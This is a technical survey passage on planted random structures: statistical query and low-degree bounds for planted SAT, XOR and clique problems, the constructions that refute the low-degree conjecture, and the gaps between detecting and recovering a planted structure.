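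Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2014), in *Subsampled Power Iteration*, gave an algorithm that uses O(n^(r/2) ln n) clauses and runs in time proportional to that number. It keeps only r correlated literals from each clause and links one of them to the group formed by the other r − 1. Feldman and colleagues later adapted the algorithm to statistical queries by splitting the r literals into two groups, as equal in size as possible. The adapted version starts by giving every possible group of literals a random label, +1 or −1. For each group on one side, it then takes a vote among the groups on the other side that share clauses with it, and rounds the result to a new label. It repeats this with fresh clauses each time.

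In the correct labelling, each group's label shows whether the group has an even or odd number of true literals. A random labelling always correlates slightly with the correct one. For even r, once this correlation exceeds the noise, each round at least doubles it until it is substantial. After a number of rounds proportional to ln n, the labels are correct up to a global change of sign, and solving linear equations gives the assignment.

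An earlier algorithm by Coja-Oghlan, Cooper and Frieze covered all planted 3-SAT distributions, but it was guaranteed to work only with n^(3/2) · (ln n)¹⁰ clauses. For 10,000 variables, the factor (ln n)¹⁰ alone is more than four billion.

The statistical query form of power iteration matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when r is even, but a small gap remains when r is odd. For r = 3, the algorithm uses functions that take about n² values, and for such functions the lower bound shows only that about n clauses are needed.

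The semidefinite program and power iteration both work just as well when the planted assignment violates a few clauses. The number of clauses they need depends only on r, up to constants and logarithms.

### XOR formulas and Gaussian elimination

Planted 3-XOR formulas have r = 3, so the bound for 10,000 variables is about a million clauses. Yet Gaussian elimination detects planting with fewer than 10,000 clauses. Above about 0.918 clauses per variable, the linear equations of a null formula almost always contradict each other, while those of a planted formula never do. Feldman and colleagues note that elimination also solves the planted formula with a number of clauses proportional to the number of variables.

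The theorem still holds, because elimination is not a statistical algorithm. It adds equations together, and a contradiction may appear only in the sum of thousands of them. Averages over clauses do not show such a relation. Elimination also needs every equation to be correct, since one wrong equation spoils every sum that includes it.

A little noise therefore stops Gaussian elimination. Suppose the generator replaces a fraction ε of the clauses with null ones. This multiplies every Fourier coefficient except the one for the empty set by 1 − ε, so r stays the same and power iteration still works. But half of the replaced clauses give wrong equations, which stop elimination just as clauses with two true literals do in planted 3-SAT formulas close to XOR.

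Noise is a drawback for benchmarks because the planted assignment no longer satisfies the formula. It violates one in eight of the replaced clauses in 3-SAT, or one clause in 800 when ε = 0.01. Distributions with r below k avoid this. In the 4-SAT example with r = 3, any three literals of a clause have a 62.5 per cent chance of including an odd number of true ones. A solver that uses three literals at a time therefore faces an XOR problem in which 37.5 per cent of the equations are wrong, although the planted assignment satisfies every clause.

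Feldman and colleagues conjecture that, with any constant amount of noise, every polynomial-time algorithm needs about n^(r/2) clauses. To exclude elimination, their first version of the conjecture instead ruled out only distributions described by a low-degree polynomial modulo 2. Applebaum and Lovett refuted that version in *Algebraic Attacks against Random Local Functions and Their Countermeasures* (2016).

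Goldreich's generator, from cryptography, poses a related problem. It computes each output bit by applying a fixed rule to a few randomly chosen bits of an n-bit secret input, and the outputs should look random. One proposed rule XORs some of the chosen bits with the AND of the others. According to *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025), Applebaum and Lovett showed that this rule's outputs stop looking random once there are n^2.01 of them, however many bits the rule uses.

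A short calculation makes the exponent plausible. If we guess that one secret bit is 0, we are right half the time. Every output that uses this bit in its AND part then becomes a linear equation, because the AND is 0. These outputs make up a constant/n fraction of the total, so n^2.01 outputs give more than n equations, which is enough for Gaussian elimination to find a contradiction if the outputs are random. If the XOR part has ten bits, the corresponding r is 10 and statistical algorithms would need about n⁵ outputs.

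Lower bounds for other restricted classes have the same weakness:

- **Backtracking:** *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (2021) describes a proof that Goldreich's function with a three-bit XOR rule resists "myopic" backtracking, in which the solver sees only part of the output at each step. Elimination breaks the same function easily.
- **Parity tests:** Applebaum and Lovett also constructed a generator, each of whose outputs depends on a bounded number of input bits, that passes every test based on the parity of a fixed set of outputs. A polynomial-time algorithm can still distinguish it from random bits.

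The weakness also affects the evidence for a well-known conjecture. Feige hypothesised in 2002 that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute most null 3-SAT formulas at constant density, where refuting means recognising a formula as unsatisfiable without ever rejecting a satisfiable one. Feldman and colleagues prove this for statistical algorithms, with a bound of about n^(3/2) clauses. But their proof uses noiseless XOR formulas, the only satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with r = 3. Without them, the bound supports only Feige's weaker hypothesis, which concerns algorithms that must also accept every formula with an assignment satisfying almost all its clauses.

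### Planting in only some of the constraints

Berthet and Ellenberg (2019), in *Detection of Planted Solutions for Flat Satisfiability Problems*, examine the role of exact satisfaction in a generalisation of k-SAT. A k-SAT clause excludes the assignments that give k variables particular values. In their generalisation, a constraint excludes the assignments that satisfy k linear equations modulo 2, each involving any number of variables. They plant a solution by drawing constraints uniformly from those that do not exclude it.

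Unlike naive k-SAT, this planting is quiet without any weighting. A k-SAT clause treats similar assignments similarly, which makes the number of solutions vary. With general linear equations, every pair of distinct assignments is equivalent to every other pair, so Z stays close to its average. The total variation distance tends to zero up to the satisfiability threshold, at

ln 2 / (−ln(1 − 2^(−k)))

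constraints per variable, or 5.19 for k = 3. Above this density, exhaustive search detects planting with vanishing error.

Berthet and Ellenberg's efficient test needs many more constraints than exhaustive search. A constraint allows an assignment if at least one of the k equations fails, which means that a product of k linear expressions is zero modulo 2. Multiplying out the product gives a polynomial of degree k. The test replaces every product of variables with a new unknown and solves the resulting linear system by elimination. With 100 variables and k = 3, there are about 167,000 unknowns, and the guarantee requires about 866,000 constraints, compared with about 520 for exhaustive search.

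In light planting, each constraint respects the planted solution only with probability π and otherwise comes from the null distribution. For constant π, an algorithm with unlimited computation still needs a number of constraints proportional to n. But the linear system generally no longer has a solution, and the efficient test fails.

Berthet and Ellenberg prove that detecting light planting is at least as hard as learning parity with noise. That problem is to find a hidden solution from random linear equations modulo 2, where each right-hand side is wrong with probability η. Reversing the right-hand side of a noisy equation and adding k − 1 random equations produces a lightly planted constraint with π = 1 − 2η. The best known algorithms for learning parity with noise take time 2^(O(n/log n)), and cryptographers rely on the problem's difficulty.

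Light planting changes little for a statistical algorithm. It multiplies every difference between planted and null averages by π, so an algorithm can compensate by using 1/π² times as many constraints, which is 23 per cent more for π = 0.9. A statistical algorithm that detected full planting efficiently would therefore detect light planting too, and would solve learning parity with noise. Kearns proved that a statistical algorithm needs exponentially many queries to do that. So no statistical algorithm detects even full planting efficiently, although elimination does so with about n^k constraints.

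Statistical query bounds apply to methods that tolerate noise, and they are the same, up to constants, whether the planted assignment satisfies all the constraints or only more of them than expected. If it satisfies all of them, one has to check separately whether an algebraic algorithm can exploit that.

### Planting several solutions with a linear code

Ahmadi and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, extend the statistical query bound to formulas with many planted solutions at chosen distances from each other.

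Generators that draw the truth pattern independently of the variables cannot do this. Suppose σ is the planted assignment, and a second assignment σ′ differs from it on at least k variables and agrees with it on at least k. For any pattern it uses, the generator can produce a clause whose literals true under σ are on variables where the two assignments differ, and whose other literals are on variables where they agree. Every literal in this clause is false under σ′. The argument doesn't apply to the complement of σ, which agrees with σ on no variables, so Achlioptas and colleagues could plant it as a second solution.

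Ahmadi and colleagues therefore let the signs depend on which variables are in the clause. They choose the signs using a binary linear [k, t, r] code. This is a set of 2^t strings of k bits, closed under addition modulo 2, in which any two strings differ in at least r places. Such a code allows up to 2^t − 1 planted solutions and keeps the signs of any r − 1 literals uniform.

The [7, 3, 4] code shows how this works for clauses with seven literals. Three sets of positions generate it:

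- A = {1, 3, 5, 7}
- B = {2, 3, 6, 7}
- C = {4, 5, 6, 7}

Suppose there are seven solutions to plant, and the generator has picked seven variables. For each solution, it counts the variables in A that are true. The count has the same parity, say even, for at least four solutions. The generator then requires an odd number of variables in A to appear without negation. In each of these four solutions, an odd number of literals in A are then true, so at least one is true and the clause holds.

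At most three solutions remain. At least two of them have the same parity on B, and the generator fixes the parity of the signs in B to suit them. It then fixes the parity of the signs in C to suit the last solution. With eight solutions, one could be left over, so the limit is 2³ − 1 = 7.

Finally, the generator draws the signs uniformly from the 16 of 128 possible combinations that meet the three parity conditions. Adding these conditions together gives four more, on {1, 2, 5, 6}, {1, 3, 4, 6}, {2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 7}. All seven conditions involve exactly four positions, so on any three positions, each of the eight sign combinations occurs in exactly two of the 16.

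Their main theorem covers fewer than 2^t solutions and gives a statistical query bound of about n^(r/2) clauses. For t = 3 and r = 4, it covers up to seven solutions and the bound is about n² clauses, which matches the construction. With 10,000 variables, the bound is about 10⁸ clauses.

A simple test shows that the exponent cannot be larger for this code. In a planted formula, the parity of the signs in A depends only on which four variables appear there, so two clauses with the same four variables in A always have the same parity. Among 10⁸ clauses there are about twelve such pairs. In a null formula, each pair has equal parity with probability 1/2, and all the pairs match in about one formula in 400.

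Other codes of length seven trade solutions against clauses.

| Code | Planted solutions | Signs uniform on any | Statistical query bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [7, 1, 7] | 1 | 6 literals | n^3.5 |
| [7, 3, 4] | 7 | 3 literals | n² |
| [7, 4, 3] | 15 | 2 literals | n^1.5 |
| [7, 6, 2] | 63 | 1 literal | n |

The code in the top row contains only 0000000 and 1111111, and the generator reduces to ordinary 7-XOR. For long clauses, a classical bound on codes guarantees that the number of solutions can grow exponentially with k while r stays a constant fraction of k. For example, with 100 literals per clause, one can plant about 2⁵⁰ solutions and still have r = 11.

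If the solutions were known in advance, a test could check whether they satisfy the formula. The generator therefore draws one random assignment per formula, takes the variables it sets to true, and flips those variables in every solution. Because the same variables flip in each solution, the distances between solutions don't change. A benchmark designer could choose three solutions that differ from each other in at most 100 variables, and four others that differ from those three in thousands.

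Ahmadi and colleagues also prove a worst-case result about formulas that have either no solutions or very many. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's models disproved that hypothesis in October 2026, as Moon reported, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The statistical query bound does not depend on the hypothesis.

Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on Gaussian elimination can solve their formulas, and suggest adding a little noise. With one planted solution, elimination needs only about n clauses. With seven, the attack is less direct, because a given solution may satisfy only one of a clause's three parity conditions. Each clause is then a constraint of Berthet and Ellenberg's type with k = 3, and their linear system has about n³/6 unknowns. Elimination on this system seems to need more clauses than the test that compares pairs.

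## Low-degree tests as evidence that a planted structure is hidden

Statistical query bounds suit formulas, which have many independent clauses to average over. A graph with a planted clique is a single sample, and researchers mostly study such problems using low-degree tests. A low-degree test computes a polynomial in the entries of the instance and returns "planted" if the value exceeds a threshold. Researchers use the polynomial's degree as a proxy for the amount of computation.

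### The low-degree advantage

To score a polynomial f, one divides the difference between its planted and null means by its standard deviation under the null distribution:

(planted mean of f − null mean of f) / (null standard deviation of f).

The low-degree advantage is the largest score of any polynomial of degree at most D. With no limit on the degree, the best polynomial is the likelihood ratio Z/E[Z], and the squared advantage is the variance of Z/E[Z]. Limiting the degree keeps only the part of this variance that low-degree polynomials can capture. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira, 2019) presents the method as likelihood ratio testing with limited computation.

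Many familiar tests are polynomials of low degree. The number of edges has degree 1. The spread of the vertex degrees has degree 2, because squaring a vertex's degree multiplies pairs of edges. The number of cycles of length ℓ has degree ℓ.

The sum of the 2k-th powers of the eigenvalues of a matrix A equals the trace of A^(2k), which is a polynomial of degree 2k in the entries of A. The top eigenvalue is not itself a polynomial in the entries, but it dominates this sum as k grows. With 10,000 vertices and a planted clique of 200, the top eigenvalue is about 250 and contributes more to the sum of 24th powers than the other 9,999 eigenvalues together. Whenever the top eigenvalue exceeds the others by a constant factor, a degree proportional to log n is enough for it to dominate.

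Kunisky and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. If the advantage stays bounded at degrees well above log n, no spectral test of a standard kind works with a false alarm probability smaller than every inverse power of n. This is why researchers treat degree log n as the counterpart of polynomial time, even though computing a polynomial of that degree term by term takes time n^(O(log n)).

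### The planted clique as a sum over small subgraphs

When the null edges are fair coin flips, the advantage has an explicit formula. Each vertex pair has the value +1 if it is an edge and −1 if it is not, and for each non-empty set of pairs we take the product of the values. Under the null distribution, these products have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The squared advantage is therefore the sum of the squares of their means under the planted distribution, over all such sets of at most D pairs.

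As with the signed counts of small patterns, a product equals 1 if all its vertices belong to the planted clique and averages zero otherwise. A product on v vertices therefore has a mean of about (s/n)^v in the planted graph.

There are about n²/2 single pairs, and each contributes (s/n)⁴, for a total of

s⁴/(2n²).

The single-edge term, s⁴/(2n²), is the square of the shift in the edge count. The roughly n³/2 two-edge paths add s⁶/(2n³), the square of the shift in the spread of the degrees. In general, a shape with v vertices contributes λ^(2v)/a, where λ = s/√n and a is the number of ways to permute the shape's vertices without changing its edges. For n = 10,000, the first few terms are as follows.

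| Shape | Contribution | s = 50 | s = 100 | s = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edge | λ⁴/2 | 0.031 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Path with two edges | λ⁶/2 | 0.008 | 0.50 | 32 |
| Triangle | λ⁶/6 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 11 |
| Cycle of length four | λ⁸/8 | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 32 |

For cliques of size n^(1/2 − δ), each additional vertex in a shape multiplies the shape's contribution by n^(−2δ). The number of shapes also grows with the number of vertices v, because v labelled vertices allow 2^(v(v−1)/2) graphs. This growth outweighs the decrease in contribution only when v exceeds about 4δ log₂ n, and most graphs on that many vertices have on the order of (log n)² edges. The squared advantage therefore stays small up to a degree of nearly (log n)².

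Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, states that if s is a power of n below √n, no polynomial whose degree is much smaller than (log n/log log n)² detects the clique, even weakly in the sense of means and variances. If s is a power of n above √n, counting edges is enough to detect it. Wein considers the degree bound nearly the best possible, because brute force looks for cliques with a multiple of log n vertices, and checking one involves about (log n)² edges.

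Nearly all the evidence of planting can lie in polynomials of high degree. At s = 40, single edges contribute only 0.013 to the squared advantage. But a null graph with 10,000 vertices contains a 40-clique with probability below 10^(−122), so the variance of Z/E[Z], which includes terms of every degree, exceeds 10^122.

### From a small advantage to hardness

The argument that a bounded advantage makes detection hard involves three claims:

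1. No polynomial of degree D has planted and null means that are many standard deviations apart.
2. No other way of using such polynomials detects planting reliably.
3. No polynomial-time algorithm does better than polynomials of degree slightly above log n.

The claim about means follows from the definition of the advantage, but its converse is false. Suppose a generator plants a large clique only half the time and otherwise outputs a null graph. This only halves the advantage, but any test that rarely raises false alarms misses half of the generator's output.

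A low-degree polynomial can reveal planting even when every low-degree polynomial has the same mean under the planted and null distributions. Suppose the planted distribution is uniform over strings of n bits with an even number of ones. Any n − 1 of the bits are independent fair coins, so the advantage is zero up to degree n − 1. Yet the number of ones, a polynomial of degree 1, is always even under planting and is odd half the time under the null. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, point out that equal means do not guarantee equal distributions, and ask when noise closes this gap. Noise closes it in this example. If each of 1,000 bits is replaced by a fresh coin flip with probability 1 per cent, the number of ones is even with probability 0.50002.

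The claim about all polynomial-time algorithms is false as it stands, since Gaussian elimination solves XOR formulas that low-degree tests cannot tell from null ones. In 2018 Hopkins therefore proposed a conjecture with extra conditions. In its polynomial-time form, it states that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves strong detection if the advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c), for some constant c > 0, and three conditions hold:

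- **Independent null entries.** Under the null distribution, the entries are independent coin flips.
- **Symmetry.** Relabelling the vertices does not change the planted distribution.
- **Noise.** After planting, every entry is replaced by a fresh coin flip with some fixed probability ε.

Noise multiplies the planted mean of a product of d entries by (1 − ε)^d. With ε = 0.01, a product of ten entries keeps 90 per cent of its mean, while a product of 1,000 keeps 0.004 per cent. Noise therefore weakens high-degree evidence far more than low-degree evidence, and it stops Gaussian elimination from working.

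The conjecture includes a symmetry condition because of error-correcting codes. A random codeword of a suitable code looks uniform on any small set of positions, but a decoder can detect it even after some errors. The symmetry condition was meant to prevent this by shuffling the positions. Holmgren and Wein used such codes in 2021 to show that the conjecture fails without the condition.

Until 2025 the main support for the conjecture was that low-degree predictions had matched the widely believed limits of efficient algorithms on a range of problems. Kunisky and colleagues list such matches for planted cliques, communities in networks, and several hidden-signal problems for matrices and tensors. These matches are little evidence that the conjecture holds for problems designed to violate it.

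### A hidden polynomial

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a problem by hiding a code that survives both shuffling and noise. The generator draws a secret polynomial p with m random coefficients over a finite field of about n elements. For each of n/2 vertices, it picks a random field element x, computes p(x), and writes both in binary. These bits determine the vertex's edges to a small set of special vertices. All other edges are decided by coin flips, and a random relabelling hides which vertices are special.

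With 10,000 vertices, a field of 2^14 = 16,384 elements would be enough. There would be 28 special vertices, 14 for the bits of x and 14 for the bits of p(x).

The values of p at any m different points are independent and uniform, so any m − 1 edges of the graph are independent, each present with probability 1/2. The advantage is therefore exactly zero up to degree m − 1, and m can be as large as n^(1−6ε). Under a more general form of the conjecture, degree D corresponds to a running time of roughly n^D, so detection would take nearly exponential time.

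The algorithm of Buhai and colleagues runs in only n^(O(log n)) time. It tries every ordered choice of special vertices, reads off the pairs (x, p(x)), and runs a list decoder on them. The list decoder finds all polynomials of limited degree that pass through enough of the given points. In a null graph, there is no such polynomial.

The algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time because it guesses the special vertices. If the input is a three-dimensional array whose two short sides hold the special positions, the algorithm can try all their orderings in polynomial time. But this input lacks the symmetry that the conjecture requires, so the polynomial-time version remained open for another year.

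### A hidden rank deficit

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Songtao Mao, 2026) refutes the conjecture with a graph in which no vertex is special. Each vertex has a hidden string of m bits, where m is a multiple of log n. A fixed list of polynomials modulo 2, each of degree at most r, turns this string into a longer vector of about (log n)^r bits. The generator draws a random bilinear rule B, which takes two vectors and returns one bit, and joins two vertices if B returns 1 for their vectors. Finally, it shuffles the vertices.

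Mao chooses the hidden strings so that no small group of vectors sums to zero modulo 2, which makes every small group linearly independent. A random bilinear rule gives independent fair coin flips on linearly independent vectors, so any set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) edges has exactly the same distribution as in the null model. With r = 3, the advantage is zero up to a degree of order (log n)², which is higher than the conjecture requires.

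The test looks for linear dependence in five steps:

1. Take a multiple of log n vertices as anchors, and √n other vertices.
2. For each of the others, write its edges to the anchors as a column of bits.
3. Lengthen every column by appending the products of up to t of its bits, where t is a small multiple of log n.
4. Compute the rank of the lengthened columns modulo 2 by Gaussian elimination.
5. Return "planted" if the rank is less than √n.

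The products make the columns of a null graph almost surely linearly independent. Without them, each column would have fewer entries than there are columns, so the columns would be dependent in both models. In a planted graph, every bit of a column is a polynomial of degree at most r in the m bits of the vertex's hidden string, so a product of t bits has degree at most rt. The space of such polynomials has dimension below n^(1/4), so the rank of the columns is also below n^(1/4). The test takes O(n²) time, proportional to the size of the graph.

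Each column depends on only O(log n) edges, so if ε is a small enough constant, the noise leaves more than n^(1/4) columns unchanged. These columns are still linearly dependent. Each of the other columns can raise the rank by at most one, so the rank of the whole matrix stays below √n.

Both counterexamples survive noise because their evidence comes in blocks of order log n entries. Noise leaves a whole block unchanged with probability (1 − ε)^(c log n), which is a small negative power of n, and there are enough blocks to compensate. Elimination on an XOR formula, by contrast, needs about n correct equations at once.

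Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains efficiently detectable after noise, but knows of no natural condition that does so. Neither construction speeds up the search for planted cliques. Buhai and colleagues think the decades of failed attempts on that problem are perhaps as strong as any evidence of hardness. They urge caution with new problems, such as those from cryptography, where a low-degree calculation may be the only evidence.

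### A spectral test that low-degree polynomials miss

Even spectral tests are covered only if the gap between eigenvalues is wide enough. If the top eigenvalue exceeds the others by a factor of 1 + δ, the matrix must be raised to a power of about (ln n)/δ before that eigenvalue dominates the trace. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the resulting test has a degree of more than 9,000.

Buhai and colleagues used this weakness to build a second example. Their null matrices have random eigenvectors and no positive eigenvalues, while their planted matrices have a single eigenvalue slightly above zero. Computing the top eigenvalue tells the two apart in polynomial time, even after mixing in a small multiple of an independent null matrix, but the low-degree advantage vanishes up to a degree of about n^(1/3). Hopkins's conjecture does not cover this example because the entries of the null matrices are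 not independent, but researchers often apply low-degree calculations to such models too.

### What a vanishing advantage does prove

For some distributions, if low-degree tests fail, then slow tests fail too once noise is added. Hsieh and colleagues consider strings of n bits whose planted distribution does not change when the bits are reordered. If the low-degree advantage tends to zero at degree C log n for a large enough constant C, then adding noise makes the total variation distance between the planted and null strings tend to zero as well.

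The proof uses the symmetry that if every order of the bits is equally likely, only the number of ones can help distinguish planted from random instances. The problem therefore reduces to comparing two distributions of a single number. Low-degree polynomials control the broad shape of these distributions, and noise smooths out fine detail, such as whether the number is even or odd.

The same theorem cannot hold for graphs, which have less symmetry because relabelling vertices moves the edges in a coordinated way. A planted clique of n^0.4 vertices has vanishing advantage, but after a little noise it still has far more edges than any group of that size in a null graph, so exhaustive search finds it. For matrices with Gaussian entries, Hsieh and colleagues prove the weaker result that, after noise, the signed count of any one fixed connected subgraph has nearly the same distribution under planting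 as under the null.

*Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) recovers the strong conclusion for some planted graphs. The null graph is sparse, with average degree d. The generator takes a copy of a fixed graph, deletes each of its edges with probability ε as noise, and plants what remains at a random position. If the advantage vanishes up to degree D and the treewidth of the planted graph is much smaller than D/log n, the noisy planted graphs become statistically indistinguishable from null ones.

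Treewidth measures how many vertices the pieces must share when one repeatedly cuts up a graph. It is 1 for a path or any other tree with at least one edge, and s − 1 for a clique of s vertices. Chen and Li cut each large pattern into pieces of at most D edges, which the low-degree assumption controls. Putting the pieces back together introduces a factor of n for every shared vertex, while noise contributes a factor of (1 − ε)² for every edge. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the noise factors from about 44 edges cancel the factor from one shared vertex. Paths and other trees have enough edges per shared vertex for this, but cliques do not.

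When d is at most 1, the null graph has no giant component, and the theorem holds for every planted graph whose advantage vanishes at some degree well above log n. For larger d, the theorem needs some condition on the structure. Chen and Li construct planted graphs whose advantage vanishes up to degree (log n)², but an unlimited test can still detect them after noise is added.

### Using a hidden structure to rule out certificates

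Planting can also show that some facts about null instances are hard to certify. An algorithm certifies that null graphs have no independent set of size s if it confirms this for almost all of them and never confirms it for a graph that has one. This algorithm also tests for planting, because it never gives that confirmation for a graph with a planted independent set of size s. So if a generator can hide the planted set from all efficient tests, no efficient algorithm can certify that null graphs have no such set.

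Kothari and colleagues apply this to random hypergraphs in which each group of ℓ vertices forms an edge with probability p. An independent set is a set of vertices that contains no complete edge. Their algorithm certifies that no independent set is larger than about √n/p^(1/ℓ), up to constants and, for sparse hypergraphs with odd ℓ, some further losses. To argue that efficient algorithms cannot do much better, they use the hypergraph version of their planted distribution for graphs, which hides sets of nearly this size from polynomials of degree slightly above log n. Ordinary planting hides only smaller sets, up to about √n/p^(1/(2ℓ)).

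For a million vertices, ℓ = 4 and p = 0.0001, the certified bound is about 10,000, ignoring constants, although the largest independent set has only around a hundred vertices. Ordinary planting would have supported a barrier at only about 3,200. The argument for the higher barrier still assumes that if low-degree tests fail on this particular planted distribution, detecting the planted structure is actually hard.

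## Detecting a planted structure without being able to find it

Counting the edges of a graph can show that it contains a hidden group without revealing anything about which vertices belong to it. For planted cliques, detection and recovery become practical at about the same clique size. In other problems, detection is easy over a wide range of parameters where recovery is either impossible or has no known efficient algorithm. The difficulty of recovery also depends on the planted structure. According to *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026), efficient algorithms can recover certain planted trees and paths as soon as recovery is possible at all.

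### Degrees of success

While strong detection requires both error rates to tend to zero, weak detection only requires their sum to stay below 1 by a fixed amount. Recovery also has degrees. If the planted structure is a group of s vertices, an algorithm that returns s vertices achieves

- **partial recovery** if it finds a fixed share of the group,
- **almost exact recovery** if it misses only a vanishing share,
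- **exact recovery** if it returns precisely the group.

For assignments and colourings, partial recovery means doing clearly better than a random guess. In the literature, "weak recovery" can mean either partial or almost exact recovery.

The three degrees of recovery require similar signal strengths when a group of more than √n vertices is hidden in a dense graph. In *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique*, Bresler and Jiang (2023) turn partial recovery into exact recovery, which requires a slightly stronger signal. From one graph they generate several copies with the same hidden group, independent noise and a weaker signal. They run the algorithm on every copy and keep the vertices it returns most often. The number of copies only needs to be a power of log s.

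### When a recovered structure proves planting

An algorithm that recovers a planted structure can usually also detect one, because we can check its output. If it returns a clique of 100 vertices in a graph with 10,000, the graph is almost certainly planted, since the largest clique in a null graph of that size has about 21 vertices.

The check fails if null instances contain equally good structures, as happens with colourings at low average degrees. Bresler and Jiang's version of the argument therefore requires that null graphs almost never contain a group as dense as the planted one.

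Partial recovery raises another difficulty. The output may be only faintly related to the planted structure, and the algorithm may have fitted it to the noise in the same data. Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, avoids this by splitting the data. Suppose the instance is a matrix Y with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every entry. Draw a matrix Z of fresh noise, choose a small number κ, and compute

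A = (Y + κZ)/√(1 + κ²) and B = (κY − Z)/√(1 + κ²).

If Y contains a planted signal, A and B both contain it, but their noise is independent. One can therefore run the recovery algorithm on A and measure how well its output fits B. If Y has no planted signal, any fit is due to chance.

Sometimes a detector also yields a recovery algorithm. In the planted orthogonal vectors problem, a generator hides one vector in each of k lists of n random binary vectors, so that no coordinate equals 1 in all k hidden vectors. *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025) finds the hidden vectors with a form of binary search, in which each call to the detector halves the candidates in one list. With three lists of a million vectors each, this takes about 60 calls.

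Bresler and Jiang credit Alon and colleagues with proving in 2007 that detection and recovery are equivalent for planted cliques. A simple argument makes this plausible. Suppose we keep only the vertices not joined to a given vertex. If that vertex is in the clique, no other member remains, so the remaining graph is random with no planted clique. Otherwise, about half the clique remains. A sufficiently reliable detector can therefore determine whether each vertex is in the clique.

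### Formulas that omit most of their variables

Naive planted 3-SAT is the simplest example of the gap between detecting a planted assignment and finding it. With a million variables and 115,000 clauses, a test on the signs of repeated variables detects planting at five standard deviations. But the clauses contain only 345,000 literals, so about 71 per cent of the variables appear in none of them, and the formula contains no information about their planted values. Majority vote is right for about 57 per cent of the variables that do appear. Overall, it agrees with the planted assignment on 52 per cent of the variables, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

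The gap between detection and recovery widens as n grows. With ten billion variables, detection at five standard deviations takes 11.5 million clauses, and 99.7 per cent of the variables appear in none of them. Exact recovery requires every variable to appear, which takes about (n ln n)/3 clauses, or 4.6 million for a million variables. More computation cannot recover the values of missing variables, because the clauses contain no information about them.

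### A dense group that the edge count reveals

In the planted dense subgraph problem, recovery can be possible in principle even when no efficient algorithm seems able to achieve it. Each pair of vertices has an edge with probability p₀, except that pairs inside a hidden random group of s vertices have an edge with a higher probability p₁. The planted clique is the case p₁ = 1.

A member of the group has more neighbours than other vertices. In standard deviations of the degree, the difference is about

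λ = s(p₁ − p₀)/√(n p₀(1 − p₀)),

which equals s/√n for a planted clique with p₀ = 1/2. The total number of edges shifts by

λ · s/√(2n)

standard deviations. If the group is much larger than √n, the edge count can therefore shift by a lot even when λ is small.

In a graph of a million vertices with p₀ = 0.5, planting a group of 10,000 with p₁ = 0.525 adds about 1.25 million edges. That is 3.5 standard deviations of the edge count, so a test based on the count misclassifies about 4 per cent of graphs, whether or not they contain a planted group. Finding the members is much harder. A member has on average 250 more neighbours than other vertices, but the standard deviation of the degrees is 500, so λ, the ratio of the two, is 0.5. The 10,000 vertices of highest degree include about 330 members, compared with 100 expected by chance. The top eigenvalue does not help either, because it separates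 from the other eigenvalues only when λ exceeds 1. An exhaustive search for the densest set of 10,000 vertices would find most of the group, since a graph without a planted group almost surely contains no set that dense.

The method that turns a clique detector into a recovery algorithm fails here. Among the half-million vertices not joined to a given vertex, about 4,750 are group members if that vertex is a member and 5,000 if it is not. The edge count among these vertices shifts by 1.6 standard deviations in the first case and 1.8 in the second, and the difference is too small to show whether the vertex is a member.

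For large n and constant p₀, let s = n^b with b > 1/2, and let p₁ − p₀ = n^(−a), so a larger a means a fainter group. The limits below ignore logarithmic factors.

| Group size | Known efficient algorithms recover | Edge count detects | Exhaustive search recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^0.6 | a < 0.10 | a < 0.20 | a < 0.30 |
| n^0.75 | a < 0.25 | a < 0.50 | a < 0.375 |
| n^0.9 | a < 0.40 | a < 0.80 | a < 0.45 |
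| n^b | a < b − 1/2 | a < 2b − 1 | a < b/2 |

For groups of n^0.75 vertices, when a is between 0.375 and 0.5, the edge count reveals that a group is present, but no algorithm can find it. When a is between 0.25 and 0.375, exhaustive search can find the group, but no known efficient algorithm can.

### Low-degree bounds on estimation

The low-degree advantage cannot explain this gap, because it measures detection, and counting edges is already a test of degree 1. Schramm and Wein (2020), in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials*, instead measure how well a polynomial in the edges can estimate whether a given vertex belongs to the group. The correct answer is 1 for a member and 0 for any other vertex. Always answering s/n gives a mean squared error of s/n − (s/n)². Schramm and Wein proved that if

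(p₁ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₁)) ≤ r/(D(D + 1)) · min(1, √n/s)

for some r between 0 and 1, every polynomial of degree at most D has an error of at least

s/n − (s/n)²/(1 − r²)².

With s/n = 0.01 and r = 1/2, always answering 0.01 gives an error of 0.0099, and no such polynomial gets below 0.0098. For groups larger than √n, the condition is roughly λ ≤ r/(D(D + 1)). So if λ shrinks like a power of n, the theorem rules out polynomials of every degree up to some small power of n, far above the degree log n usually used as a proxy for polynomial time.

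Tree-shaped patterns show why detecting the group is easier than estimating who is in it. Counting all copies of a tree with ℓ edges contributes about

λ^(2ℓ) · s²/n

to the squared advantage, up to a factor for the tree's symmetries. To decide whether one particular vertex is a member, only copies that contain this vertex help, and the factor s²/n disappears. In the example this factor is 100. Single edges contribute 0.25 · 100/2 = 12.5 to the evidence for planting, which is the square of 3.5, but only about 0.25 to the evidence about one vertex. Schramm and Wein's proof reflects this, because patterns with a part disconnected from the vertex drop out of their bound.

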